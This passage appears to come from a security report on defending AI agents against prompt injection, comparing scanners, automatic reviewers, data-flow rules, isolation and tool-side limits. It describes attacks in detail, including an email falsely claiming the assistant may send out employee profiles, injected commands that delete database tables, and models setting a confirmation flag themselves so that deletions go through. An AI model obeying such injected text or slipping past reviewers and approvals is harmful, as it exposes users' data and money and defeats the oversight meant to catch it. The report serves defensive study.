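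SecAlign was also worse than the original model at reporting attacks. When asked to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, it flagged 54.6 percent of 4,300 injected commands written by people, while the original model flagged 89.8 percent. The researchers suspect that the extra training suppressed the model's reactions to the usual wording of attacks without teaching it what a user has authorised. This is one open model, and commercial models are trained differently, so the result is evidence about this method more than about training in general.

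### Scanning what tools return

Before the assistant's model reads a tool's result, a scanner estimates whether it contains an injected command. The platform then passes the text on, removes the suspicious part or adds a warning. Anthropic's scanner adds a warning with instructions for Claude to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The content stays in place, so a false alarm does little harm, but a real injected command still reaches the model.

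Scanners can do very well on standard tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes such a scanner, one version of which used the general-purpose model GPT-4.1. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks described earlier, attacks succeeded 54.53 percent of the time with no defence and never with this scanner in place.

OpenAI doubts that such results carry over to more developed attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it includes a passing claim that the assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half the tests. To catch such an attack, a scanner would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

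Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured this weakness by running their paired emails through two versions of Prompt Guard, a scanner from Meta. They calculated how often each version rated an email with a false claim of authority as more suspicious than one without. A perfect scanner would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was deliberately hard, since neither kind of email contained the phrases that Prompt Guard had learned to detect. But a scanner that reads only the email also lacks the user's request, which it needs to tell whether "your assistant may reply" is a false claim.

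### Automatic reviewers

After the model proposes a call, an automatic reviewer can compare it with the user's request. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code reads files and edits those in the user's project without review, because the user can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the calls themselves. Anthropic withholds the tool results, and it also withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a call.

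The reviewer applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outside systems, weakening security settings and skipping checks on shared systems. It then checks whether the user's words authorised the action. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can add other services.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. In the second, it re-examines only the calls it flagged, this time reasoning them through. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4 percent. Adding the second stage also raised the share of attacks that got through, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

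In the earlier invoice example, this reviewer would receive the user's request for a summary and a call that forwards invoices to an outside address. It could detect from these alone that the user never asked for forwarding. If the user had instead written "pay the supplier's latest invoice", the reviewer could not tell whether the account number in the payment came from the supplier or from a stranger, because the number would arrive in a tool result either way, and the reviewer never receives tool results. Anthropic accepts this limitation so that text injected into tool results cannot reach the reviewer.

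OpenAI made the opposite choice with Auto-review, which it released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees tool results as well as the user's messages and the proposed action, and can look up missing facts. It can therefore trace an account number to its source, but an injected command can also reach it.

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit chosen folders but cannot use the network, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped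 to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, new websites, tool calls that would otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and the agent's calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, calls and tool results |
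| After a refusal | Agent looks for a safer way; repeated refusals return control to the user | Agent looks for a safer way; three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn |
| Artificial attacks stopped in the company's own tests | 94.3% of attempts to send data out | 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data |

The companies used different attacks, so the last row can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI's figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test also includes deletion and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional misses minor. They also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and do not expect systems like it to provide guarantees.

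These reviewers first appeared in coding agents and are now spreading to assistants that handle mail and documents. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps, beginning with new sessions the following week. It would email administrators of large organisations before the change reached their staff. Auto mode already covers connector calls in Claude Science, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). Claude's Chrome extension keeps some confirmation prompts, including those before purchases or sharing personal data, 9to5Mac reports.

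Anthropic's published safety data come only from Claude Code. In a coding project, the reviewer can often judge a command by its likely effect on files and servers, but it can tell much less about what a call will do when the call updates a customer record through a third-party connector.

### What outside tests of the reviewers found

Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with injected commands, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each ten times in the versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

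| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with the automatic reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The reviewer in Codex prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in Claude Code there were almost no such attacks to prevent. A rate of 0.09 percent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of Claude's result, and the test cannot be used to measure how much auto mode adds.

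Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence, if the attempts were independent. But they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and for a new scenario the same calculation allows a rate of about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so none were tuned for a model in the comparison. The firm also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

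Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and measuring how many the reviewer missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the withheld attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught, which suggests that the improvement was general.

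A determined attacker can still succeed more often than a fixed set of test scenarios. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the Zapier attack, reported in August 2026 that his attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four of five runs with each of three set-ups. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate, but they are enough to show that the rate depends on who is attacking.

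*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) argues that a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent and use it repeatedly. This is a good reason not to let a reviewer be the last control before an action that could ruin someone. Reviewers are still worth having, because they also catch an agent's mistakes that no attacker caused.

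### Checking what leaves the session

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker but also sets a refund limit in the payment system, because it expects some customers to deceive the worker. OpenAI likewise tries to limit the damage when someone deceives the model. It looks for a source (a way for an attacker to influence the assistant) combined with a sink (an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as following a link or sending data to a third party).

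Opening a web address is an important sink because the address can carry private text, as it did in the Zapier case. OpenAI checks this sink with Safe Url, which its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the platform looks for that exact address in an index of the public web. A separate program builds the index by crawling public pages and has no access to users' conversations, so an address already in the index is unlikely to hold a particular user's secrets. ChatGPT may open an address that is in the index. If the address isn't there, the platform tells ChatGPT to try another source or shows the user a warning with the address.

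If this check had existed in 2023, ChatGPT would not have silently opened the address in the Zapier demonstration, because the address would not have been in the index. The check would treat the address the same way whatever led the model to propose it, so it does not need to recognise the injected command.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and rejected it for two reasons. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an attacker could route data through one of them. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which would teach people to click through the warnings. Safe Url has a milder false alarm problem, since a harmless new page or private link may be missing from the index.

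The check applies to searches and page visits in some of OpenAI's products, and small apps that run inside ChatGPT have a sandbox that detects unexpected communication. The check does not establish that a page is truthful or free of injected commands. An index of web addresses also doesn't help with an email, because the private text is in the body of the message. Anthropic's reviewer addresses this with rules about the destination. It determines whether a repository is public, private or trusted before Claude sends code there, and it is designed never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

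### Data-flow rules: CaMeL

A data-flow rule applies the same idea to every tool. The platform's code records where each piece of information came from and uses that record to decide how the assistant may use it. The best-known design is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a model that can use tools but never reads outside text and a model that reads outside text but has no tools.

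Willison illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send a reminder to that address.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planning model never reads it.
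3. The second model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address derives from the email, and that the email came from outside.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the platform can ask the user.

If the email also contains a command to forward the user's invoices, the command has no effect on the plan, because the program is already complete and has no step that searches for invoices. An attacker could still cause the second model to return the wrong address. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL blocks the last step, sending the reminder, because its interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted source.

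The DeepMind team reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests of newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.5 percent with it. With Claude Fable 5, the rate fell from 1.5 percent to zero, and with GPT-5.5 it was zero in both cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not mean the model is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model.

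On a second set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that the assistant completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This is partly because the planning model has to write its whole program before it knows what any tool will return. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than scanning because it generates long programs.

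With a weak model, that trade-off greatly reduces successful attacks. With the strongest models, the reduction on these tests is small, and the main benefit is the guarantee that a new form of attack cannot add steps to the plan.

The guarantee can fail when one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained an injected command, a second summarised the data, and a third received the summary inside a request to send it to a colleague. The third agent treated the entire request as its user's instruction and followed the injected command. When the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. This change lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

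### FIDES and the cost of labels

A Microsoft system called FIDES decides more selectively what to hide from the planning model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether an outsider could have written it, and the other lists who may read it. If S(x) is the set of people who may read x, then a text that draws on both x and y has the readers

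S(x) ∩ S(y)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. The summary also counts as untrusted if either file does.

Before each call, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data only to people on the list of permitted readers. Obeying an injected command to forward invoices would break both rules, because a stranger's email prompted the action and the attacker is not a permitted reader.

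The first rule, applied strictly, would disable many of the assistant's tools as soon as it reads one email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a named variable, as CaMeL does, and lets the planning model pass it to a tool without reading it. If the plan depends on the content, a separate model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker only one bit of influence, which is too little to convey a command.

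Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. An ordinary assistant carried out 152 of the attackers' commands. FIDES with its rules switched on carried out none, after the researchers excluded three cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each version completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
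|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the rules alone would have blocked, but the user still lost about 34 of every 100 tasks. A better model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

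No model can recover all of them, because FIDES refuses some tasks by design. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and do what it says, such as pay a bill. The first rule forbids this because outside text would determine the payment.

The labels in this test were also better than a platform could expect. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used. In practice, someone has to label the data without knowing where attacks will appear. They can let attacks through by marking too little data as untrusted, or block more of the user's work by marking too much.

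### The Rule of Two and isolation

A platform without labels can apply a coarser rule to the whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which resembles Willison's three-part test for data theft, limits an agent to at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

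Meta's third property extends the test to deletions and purchases. Meta's example, an imaginary Email-Bot, has all three properties because it reads new mail from anyone, searches the existing mailbox and sends replies. To comply, the platform could let it read only mail from known senders, keep it out of the older mail, or have it write drafts without sending them. Each option removes a feature people want from an email assistant.

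The rule is easy to check because the platform only has to know which tools are connected and what they can do. But it doesn't distinguish between a request to summarise a stranger's email and a request to pay that stranger if the same tools are available. An assistant with only two of the properties can also still do some harm. For example, one that reads strangers' posts and can publish, but holds no private data, might publish abuse in the user's name.

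Isolation removes one of the properties in advance. The platform runs the assistant in an environment without the user's accounts, files or network connections, so an injected command can do less. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes two ways for Claude to use the web. A built-in browser is for jobs such as research, while the Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in to mail and other accounts. A hostile page in a browser without those logins cannot make Claude send the user's mail through it. The protection ends when the user signs in to an account there, which may be necessary for Anthropic's example of collecting invoices from a vendor's portal.

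A sandbox also limits only the actions taken inside it. Codex can run thousands of commands in a sandbox without review, but a call to a mail service takes effect outside it, in the user's real account. Anthropic has found that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of work, because each new capability needs its own configuration, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who openly accept that their designs gain security by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

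### Whether an attacker can always find a way

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no design can fully avoid this trade-off. They say prompt injection is no longer mainly a problem of instructions hidden in data, because useful data often contain legitimate instructions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The assistant should pay if the claim is true and refuse otherwise. A system that ignores everything in the email will also ignore genuine approvals.

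The proof uses two situations that still look identical to the assistant after it has made every available check. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Let p be the probability that the assistant pays, which must be the same in both situations because the assistant has the same information. It refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p and pays the attacker with probability p. These two error probabilities always add up to 1, so a change in policy can only reduce one by increasing the other.

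The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether such pairs of situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not establish this. A platform that can look up the approval in the company's expense system can tell the two cases apart, which solves the problem for that claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims, while each verification method covers only some of them.

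Their most striking experiment supports the argument less than it first appears to. A language model wrote emails designed to make an assistant send a message the user had not authorised, and revised them up to 15 times. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The successful emails also worked on other companies' models between 63 and 93 percent of the time. Most often they included a fake earlier message from the user. But a platform keeps a record of what its user has typed, and ordinary code can distinguish that record from a quotation in someone's email. The assistant in the experiment had no such check, no automatic reviewer and no data-flow rules. Its failure shows how poorly a model judges authority by itself, but not that the claimed authority was impossible to verify.

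Other experiments in the same paper show that clearer information reduces the errors. The assistants received emails that combined a permitted internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

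Some claims will remain beyond any check, such as an approval that someone gave by telephone. The proof does not make every policy equally good in those cases. Suppose that a fraction a of the requests that look a certain way are attacks, that paying an attacker costs L, and that refusing a genuine request costs B. The expected cost is

a × p × L + (1 − a) × (1 − p) × B

Suppose a is the share of payment requests that are attacks, L is the loss from paying an attacker, and B is the cost of refusing a legitimate request. The expected cost is lowest when the assistant always refuses if aL is greater than (1 − a)B and always pays if it is smaller. If one request in 100 is an attack and each wrongful refusal costs $5, the assistant should pay as long as the possible loss is below $495. The platform can therefore accept plausible claims when little is at stake and require proof when a mistake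 would be expensive. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument rules out an assistant that is both fully autonomous and never deceived, but it leaves considerable room for one whose mistakes are small.

### What the platform needs to know from developers

All of these controls depend on a view of the session that no tool developer has. Most also depend on facts about the tools that the platform cannot observe itself.

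| Control | What the platform knows from the session | What it needs from tool developers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | Which text the user typed and which a tool returned | Little or nothing |
| Scanning | Every result before the model reads it | Which parts of a result outsiders wrote |
| Automatic reviewer | The user's request and all calls so far | What a call does, and on some platforms whether it needs review |
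| Check on outgoing data | What the assistant has read and where it is sending data | Where the tool passes the data next |
| Data-flow rules | How information moves from one tool to another | The format of each result, and who wrote and may read each part |
| Rule of Two and isolation | Which tools share the session | Whether a tool takes in outside text, holds private data or can change anything |

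The dependence on tool developers is clearest in Auto-review. According to OpenAI, the tool calls that go to the reviewer include those that need approval "based on their tool annotations". If a developer wrongly labels a tool as read-only, its calls may therefore skip the automatic review as well as the confirmation prompt. CaMeL's planning model also needs a description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their test sets before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

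When developers haven't provided information about a tool, the platform can assume the worst, as in MCP's defaults for tool annotations. That keeps the user safe, but the assistant completes fewer tasks. Accurate information from developers mainly allows the assistant to complete more of them. Safety depends on that information only where the platform relaxes a control because of it.

Such information also goes out of date quickly. A security firm, also called PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and 931 of them changed in six weeks, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could.

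About two in five of the Claude connectors also passed data to other AI services. The data loses the platform's labels there unless the developer preserves them, so an injected command that the platform marked as untrusted can reach another company's model as an ordinary request.

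## What only the tool developer can do

The platform's controls no longer apply once a call reaches the developer's service. The service cannot distinguish an injected call from one the user wanted, so the developer has to limit what any caller can do, including the user. These limits apply no matter which assistant makes the call.

### Narrow access

A mail tool with a read-only scope cannot send anything, but an injected command can still make the assistant search the whole mailbox, and another company's tool may then send the contents elsewhere.

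The Model Context Protocol recommends an initial scope that covers only low-risk reading. When the assistant first attempts a privileged operation, the server refuses and names the extra scope required, which the user can then grant. Developers often undermine this by offering one scope for everything, or by bundling unrelated permissions to avoid asking again. The extra step also protects the user only once, because assistants keep the scopes they have collected. After a user has allowed the assistant to send one message, a later injected command can send others.

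The server has its own login to the system behind it, often a database. The developer can give it a read-only account for most tools and a separate account with write access for the few that change something. Few developers seem to limit access this carefully. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the setup instructions of 254 public database servers with their code and found that 81.5 percent of the instructions specified more access than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for full administrative rights, although the code for 31 of those contained only commands to read and add records. The comparison leaves out queries that arrive while the server is running, so a server that runs any query the model writes may need more access than its code shows.

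In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an administrator's login to a server meant only for analysing data, then exposed the assistant to hostile text. The server sent a command to delete a table of names and email addresses, and the database ran it because the login was valid. A read-only account would have prevented the deletion, but the server could still have read the names and addresses.

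### Checking inputs against the service's own records

OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide tells plugin developers to assume that injected commands will reach their servers and to validate every input, even those the model supplies. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) adds that tools should not rely on the model to enforce limits. It recommends narrow tools, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of one that runs any query.

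A format check catches a file path outside the permitted folder, but not a correctly formatted payment request that names the wrong person. The developer can catch more by comparing the input with data it already has. A refund service can pay only the card used for the purchase, and a shop can check that a cart number belongs to the logged-in user.

An experiment in *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) illustrates how much such a check can achieve. The researchers simulated a chatbot for a water bottle shop. It had a tool for posting notices to the staff's Slack and was instructed to post in one channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. Posing as customers, the researchers tried to make it post a link of their choosing in a channel the whole company could see. Ordinary customer messages succeeded in about 37 percent of attempts, averaged over 11 models, and stricter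 general instructions to the chatbot made almost no difference.

The tool took both the channel and the topic from the model. A tool that hard-coded the channel and accepted only the listed topics would have blocked every one of these posts. OpenAI also suggests discouraging misuse in the tool's description, with words such as "Do not use to delete records". This may help prevent mistakes, but an injected command can contradict it.

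### Limits and delays on a refund tool

Suppose a shop connects an assistant to a payment service that can issue refunds. The shop has $30,000 in payments it could refund. An injected command takes over a session for two hours and makes ten calls a minute, or 1,200 calls. The developer has set a limit of $50 per call and $200 per day, and holds each refund for one hour before paying it. The largest possible loss is

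min(B, n × c, D)

where B is the money available, n is the number of calls, c is the limit per call and D is the daily limit.

| Controls in the payment service | Largest loss from the session |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
| $50 per call | $30,000, because 1,200 calls could request $60,000 |
| $50 per call and $200 per day | $200 |
| The same limits and a one-hour delay | $200 if nobody cancels the refunds; nothing if someone cancels them all in time |

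The daily limit provides nearly all of the protection. The limit per call only forces the attacker to make 600 calls instead of a few large ones, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing the attack.

These figures depend on how the developer counts. If the daily limit resets at midnight, an attacker can take $400 in a session that runs past midnight, so the limit should cover any 24-hour period. Refunds should count toward the limit when the assistant requests them. If they count only when paid, the attacker can queue hundreds at once, and the service will pay out $200 every day until someone notices.

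The limit also has to apply to the shop's account across sessions. In *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, the independent researcher realarcherl built a demonstration server that lets three calls through and asks the user before the fourth, but acknowledged that starting a new session resets the counter. If a refund limit worked this way, an attacker who can make the assistant reconnect could get around it.

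The delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds before it ends. If the shop catches them within the hour 60 percent of the time, the expected loss from such an attack falls from $200 to $80, but the worst case stays at $200. The notice should go somewhere the assistant can't access, such as the shop owner's phone, because an assistant with access to the mailbox could delete an emailed notice.

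A refund limit on each account doesn't limit the total loss across days or accounts. An injected command that goes unnoticed for 30 days can take $6,000 from one shop, and one that reaches 1,000 shops can take $200,000 in a day. The developer is well placed to notice an attack on many shops because it sees the calls from every customer and every assistant, and it can suspend refunds when the total jumps. OpenAI asks plugin developers to monitor for unusual traffic.

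This protection inconveniences the shop. It cannot use the assistant to refund an $80 order, and a shop that normally refunds $300 a day will reach the daily limit every afternoon. The developer could base the limits on each shop's history and require stronger confirmation for refunds that exceed them.

### Drafts and undo

Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have no amount to limit. A mail service can instead save a draft for the user to send, and a file service can keep deleted files in a bin for 30 days. These measures fail if the tool also lets the assistant send the draft or empty the bin, because an injected command can then complete the harmful change with one more call.

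An undo feature can't reverse a disclosure. Once an attacker has read a document, restoring the old sharing settings only prevents further reading. For actions that reveal information, the developer has to restrict the recipients in advance or ask the user first.

### What the service returns and records

A tool can leak only the data that the service gives it. OpenAI asks developers to return only the data the current request needs. For example, a parcel-tracking tool can return "arriving Tuesday" without the customer's address and payment history, which leaves much less for an attacker to steal through an injected command. The attacker can still look up one parcel after another, so the developer also needs to limit the number of lookups.

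Some of the text a tool returns comes from outsiders. A shop's product page, for example, contains the shop's own description and reviews that anyone can write. The developer knows which text comes from the shop and which from reviewers, and can put them in separate fields labeled with the author's name. The developer can also remove hidden text. A plausible lie in a review can still do harm after both steps, but the platform's data-flow rules can rely on the labels.

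Kaya and colleagues studied 17 website chatbot products. Fifteen could collect text from the site's pages automatically, and did so without separating the owner's words from other people's. Seven products then presented the collected text to the model as system messages, the role with the highest authority. The researchers also examined 100 randomly chosen shopping sites that used the most popular product, and questioned the chatbots on the 36 sites that displayed customer reviews or comments. Thirteen chatbots repeated details from the reviews, so an attacker could have put instructions into their input by posting a review. The true number is probably higher, because some of the other chatbots declined to discuss customers at all.

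Logs let the developer find out which records an assistant changed and reverse the changes, although they don't stop the attack itself. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each log to include the tool, its inputs and the prompt that led to the call. But OpenAI advises developers not to store raw prompts unless necessary, and a server usually doesn't receive the prompt. A workable compromise is for the developer to record the call with an identifier that the platform also records, so that investigators can match the two logs.

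### Confirmation by the tool's own service

A developer can also ask the user directly to approve a call, as Zapier did in 2023. The service stores the call without running it and sends the user to its own page or app. The user signs in, sees the amount and the recipient, and approves. The service then runs the call.

Kodathala and colleagues propose two conditions that such an approval must meet to protect an action. Someone who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that runs. Typing "yes" in the chat fails the first condition because the agent can write there too. An ordinary one-time code from a phone fails the second because it proves that the user has the phone, but not what the user agreed to. A hijacked assistant can therefore ask for the code and use it to approve a different call.

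A web page meets the first condition only if the assistant cannot operate it. Some assistants now work in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in, so they could open the page and press the button themselves. Using a separate phone, or a passkey that requires the user's fingerprint, prevents this.

### How MCP elicitation works now

An MCP server can ask the user questions through elicitation, which has two modes. In form mode, the platform displays the server's question and returns the user's answer. In URL mode, the user answers on a web page outside the assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to use URL mode, not form mode, to request passwords or payment credentials.

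A refund of $80 might go through URL mode as follows:

1. The assistant calls the refund tool. The server doesn't run the call but replies that it needs input, and supplies a message and a web address.
2. The platform shows the user the full address and asks for permission to open it. It may not load the page in advance, and it must open the page in a way that keeps its contents from the assistant.
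3. The server checks that the person on the page is the user whose assistant made the call. The user then approves or refuses the refund there.
4. The platform sends the call again with the answer "accept". This means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server consults its own records to see whether the user approved the refund.

Without the identity check in the third step, an attacker could start a request and send the link to somebody else, who could then complete the request believing it was their own.

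Form mode is easier to use but gives the developer less assurance, because the answer comes back through the platform and the server cannot verify that a person pressed the button. The form's default values also matter. In realarcherl's demonstration, the "Approve" box is already ticked on platforms that display default values, so a user who submits the form without reading it gives approval.

Many platforms support neither mode, and MCP doesn't specify what a server should do in that case. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined 1,000 code repositories sampled from the official MCP registry and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that by default used elicitation before a destructive action. If the platform could not relay the question, 38 of these tools refused to act and 30 went ahead. The other 100 accepted a flag that the model could set, such as "confirm=true".

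Such a flag offers little protection. In a test with five inexpensive models, Yao and colleagues hid a command to delete a user's tax records in a list of notes. The server rejected any deletion without the flag. In one set of runs, the injected text didn't mention the flag, but the models set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts, and the deletion went through.

### The European rule on payments

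European banks must tie each payment code to the amount and payee the customer sees. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* calls this dynamic linking, and requires banks to protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering.

The rule allows one code for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the listed payees, so an assistant that pays 12 invoices could ask once instead of 12 times. As worded, though, the rule doesn't tie the code to each payee's share. An attacker already on the list could gain if the amounts moved between payees, so a developer who copies the rule should tie the code to every amount.

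Payment fraud in Europe came to about €2 in every €100,000 transacted in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). The authority considers strong authentication effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, but reports a rise in cases where criminals manipulate the payer. Authentication can confirm who starts a payment but not whether that person "is being deceived" (Payment Expert, 2025).

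An assistant can deceive the payer too, as in the earlier example of a false report that a supplier has changed its bank account. Dynamic linking prevents the assistant from changing a payment after the payer approves it, but it can't correct a false belief the payer already has. A bank can help by checking the payee's name against the account, or by holding the first payment to a new account for a day.

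### Compared with the platform's prompt

| | Platform's prompt | Elicitation form | Developer's own page or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could bypass the user | A fault in the platform, or a model that may waive the prompt | A fault in the platform | A stolen login, or an assistant that controls the user's browser |
| Where it works | On that platform | On platforms that support elicitation | With any assistant, if the service can reach the user another way |
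| What the question can draw on | The conversation and the call | The service's records | The service's records |
| User's effort | A click | A click or a short form | Opening a page, perhaps signing in, then approving |
| Control over repeated questions | The platform can limit the total | Each developer sees only its own | Each developer sees only its own |

The developer's own page is the most secure choice for a single action. It is also the most work for the developer, who has to build it, and for the user, who may have 20 tools with 20 sign-in pages. Repeated requests also weaken it. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that kept asking for approval got it 45 to 60 percent of the time, even though their system limited the number of requests. The approvers were also simulated, but the tests described earlier give no reason to expect real people to do much better.

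It therefore makes sense to keep this kind of confirmation for rare and expensive actions. If a shop makes 100 refunds a month and five exceed $50, the payment service can ask the user to confirm those five on its own page and rely on the limits for the other 95.

Safeguards on the two sides can also interfere with each other, because a server can't detect whether the platform has already asked the user for approval. Yao and colleagues paired the tools in their sample with 25 popular open-source applications to calculate what would happen if every destructive tool required its own confirmation. At present, 60.7 percent of the pairs would run a destructive call with no enforced approval. If the tools required an answer through elicitation before acting, that share would fall to zero, but 71 percent of the pairs would end in a refusal because most of the applications can't relay the question.

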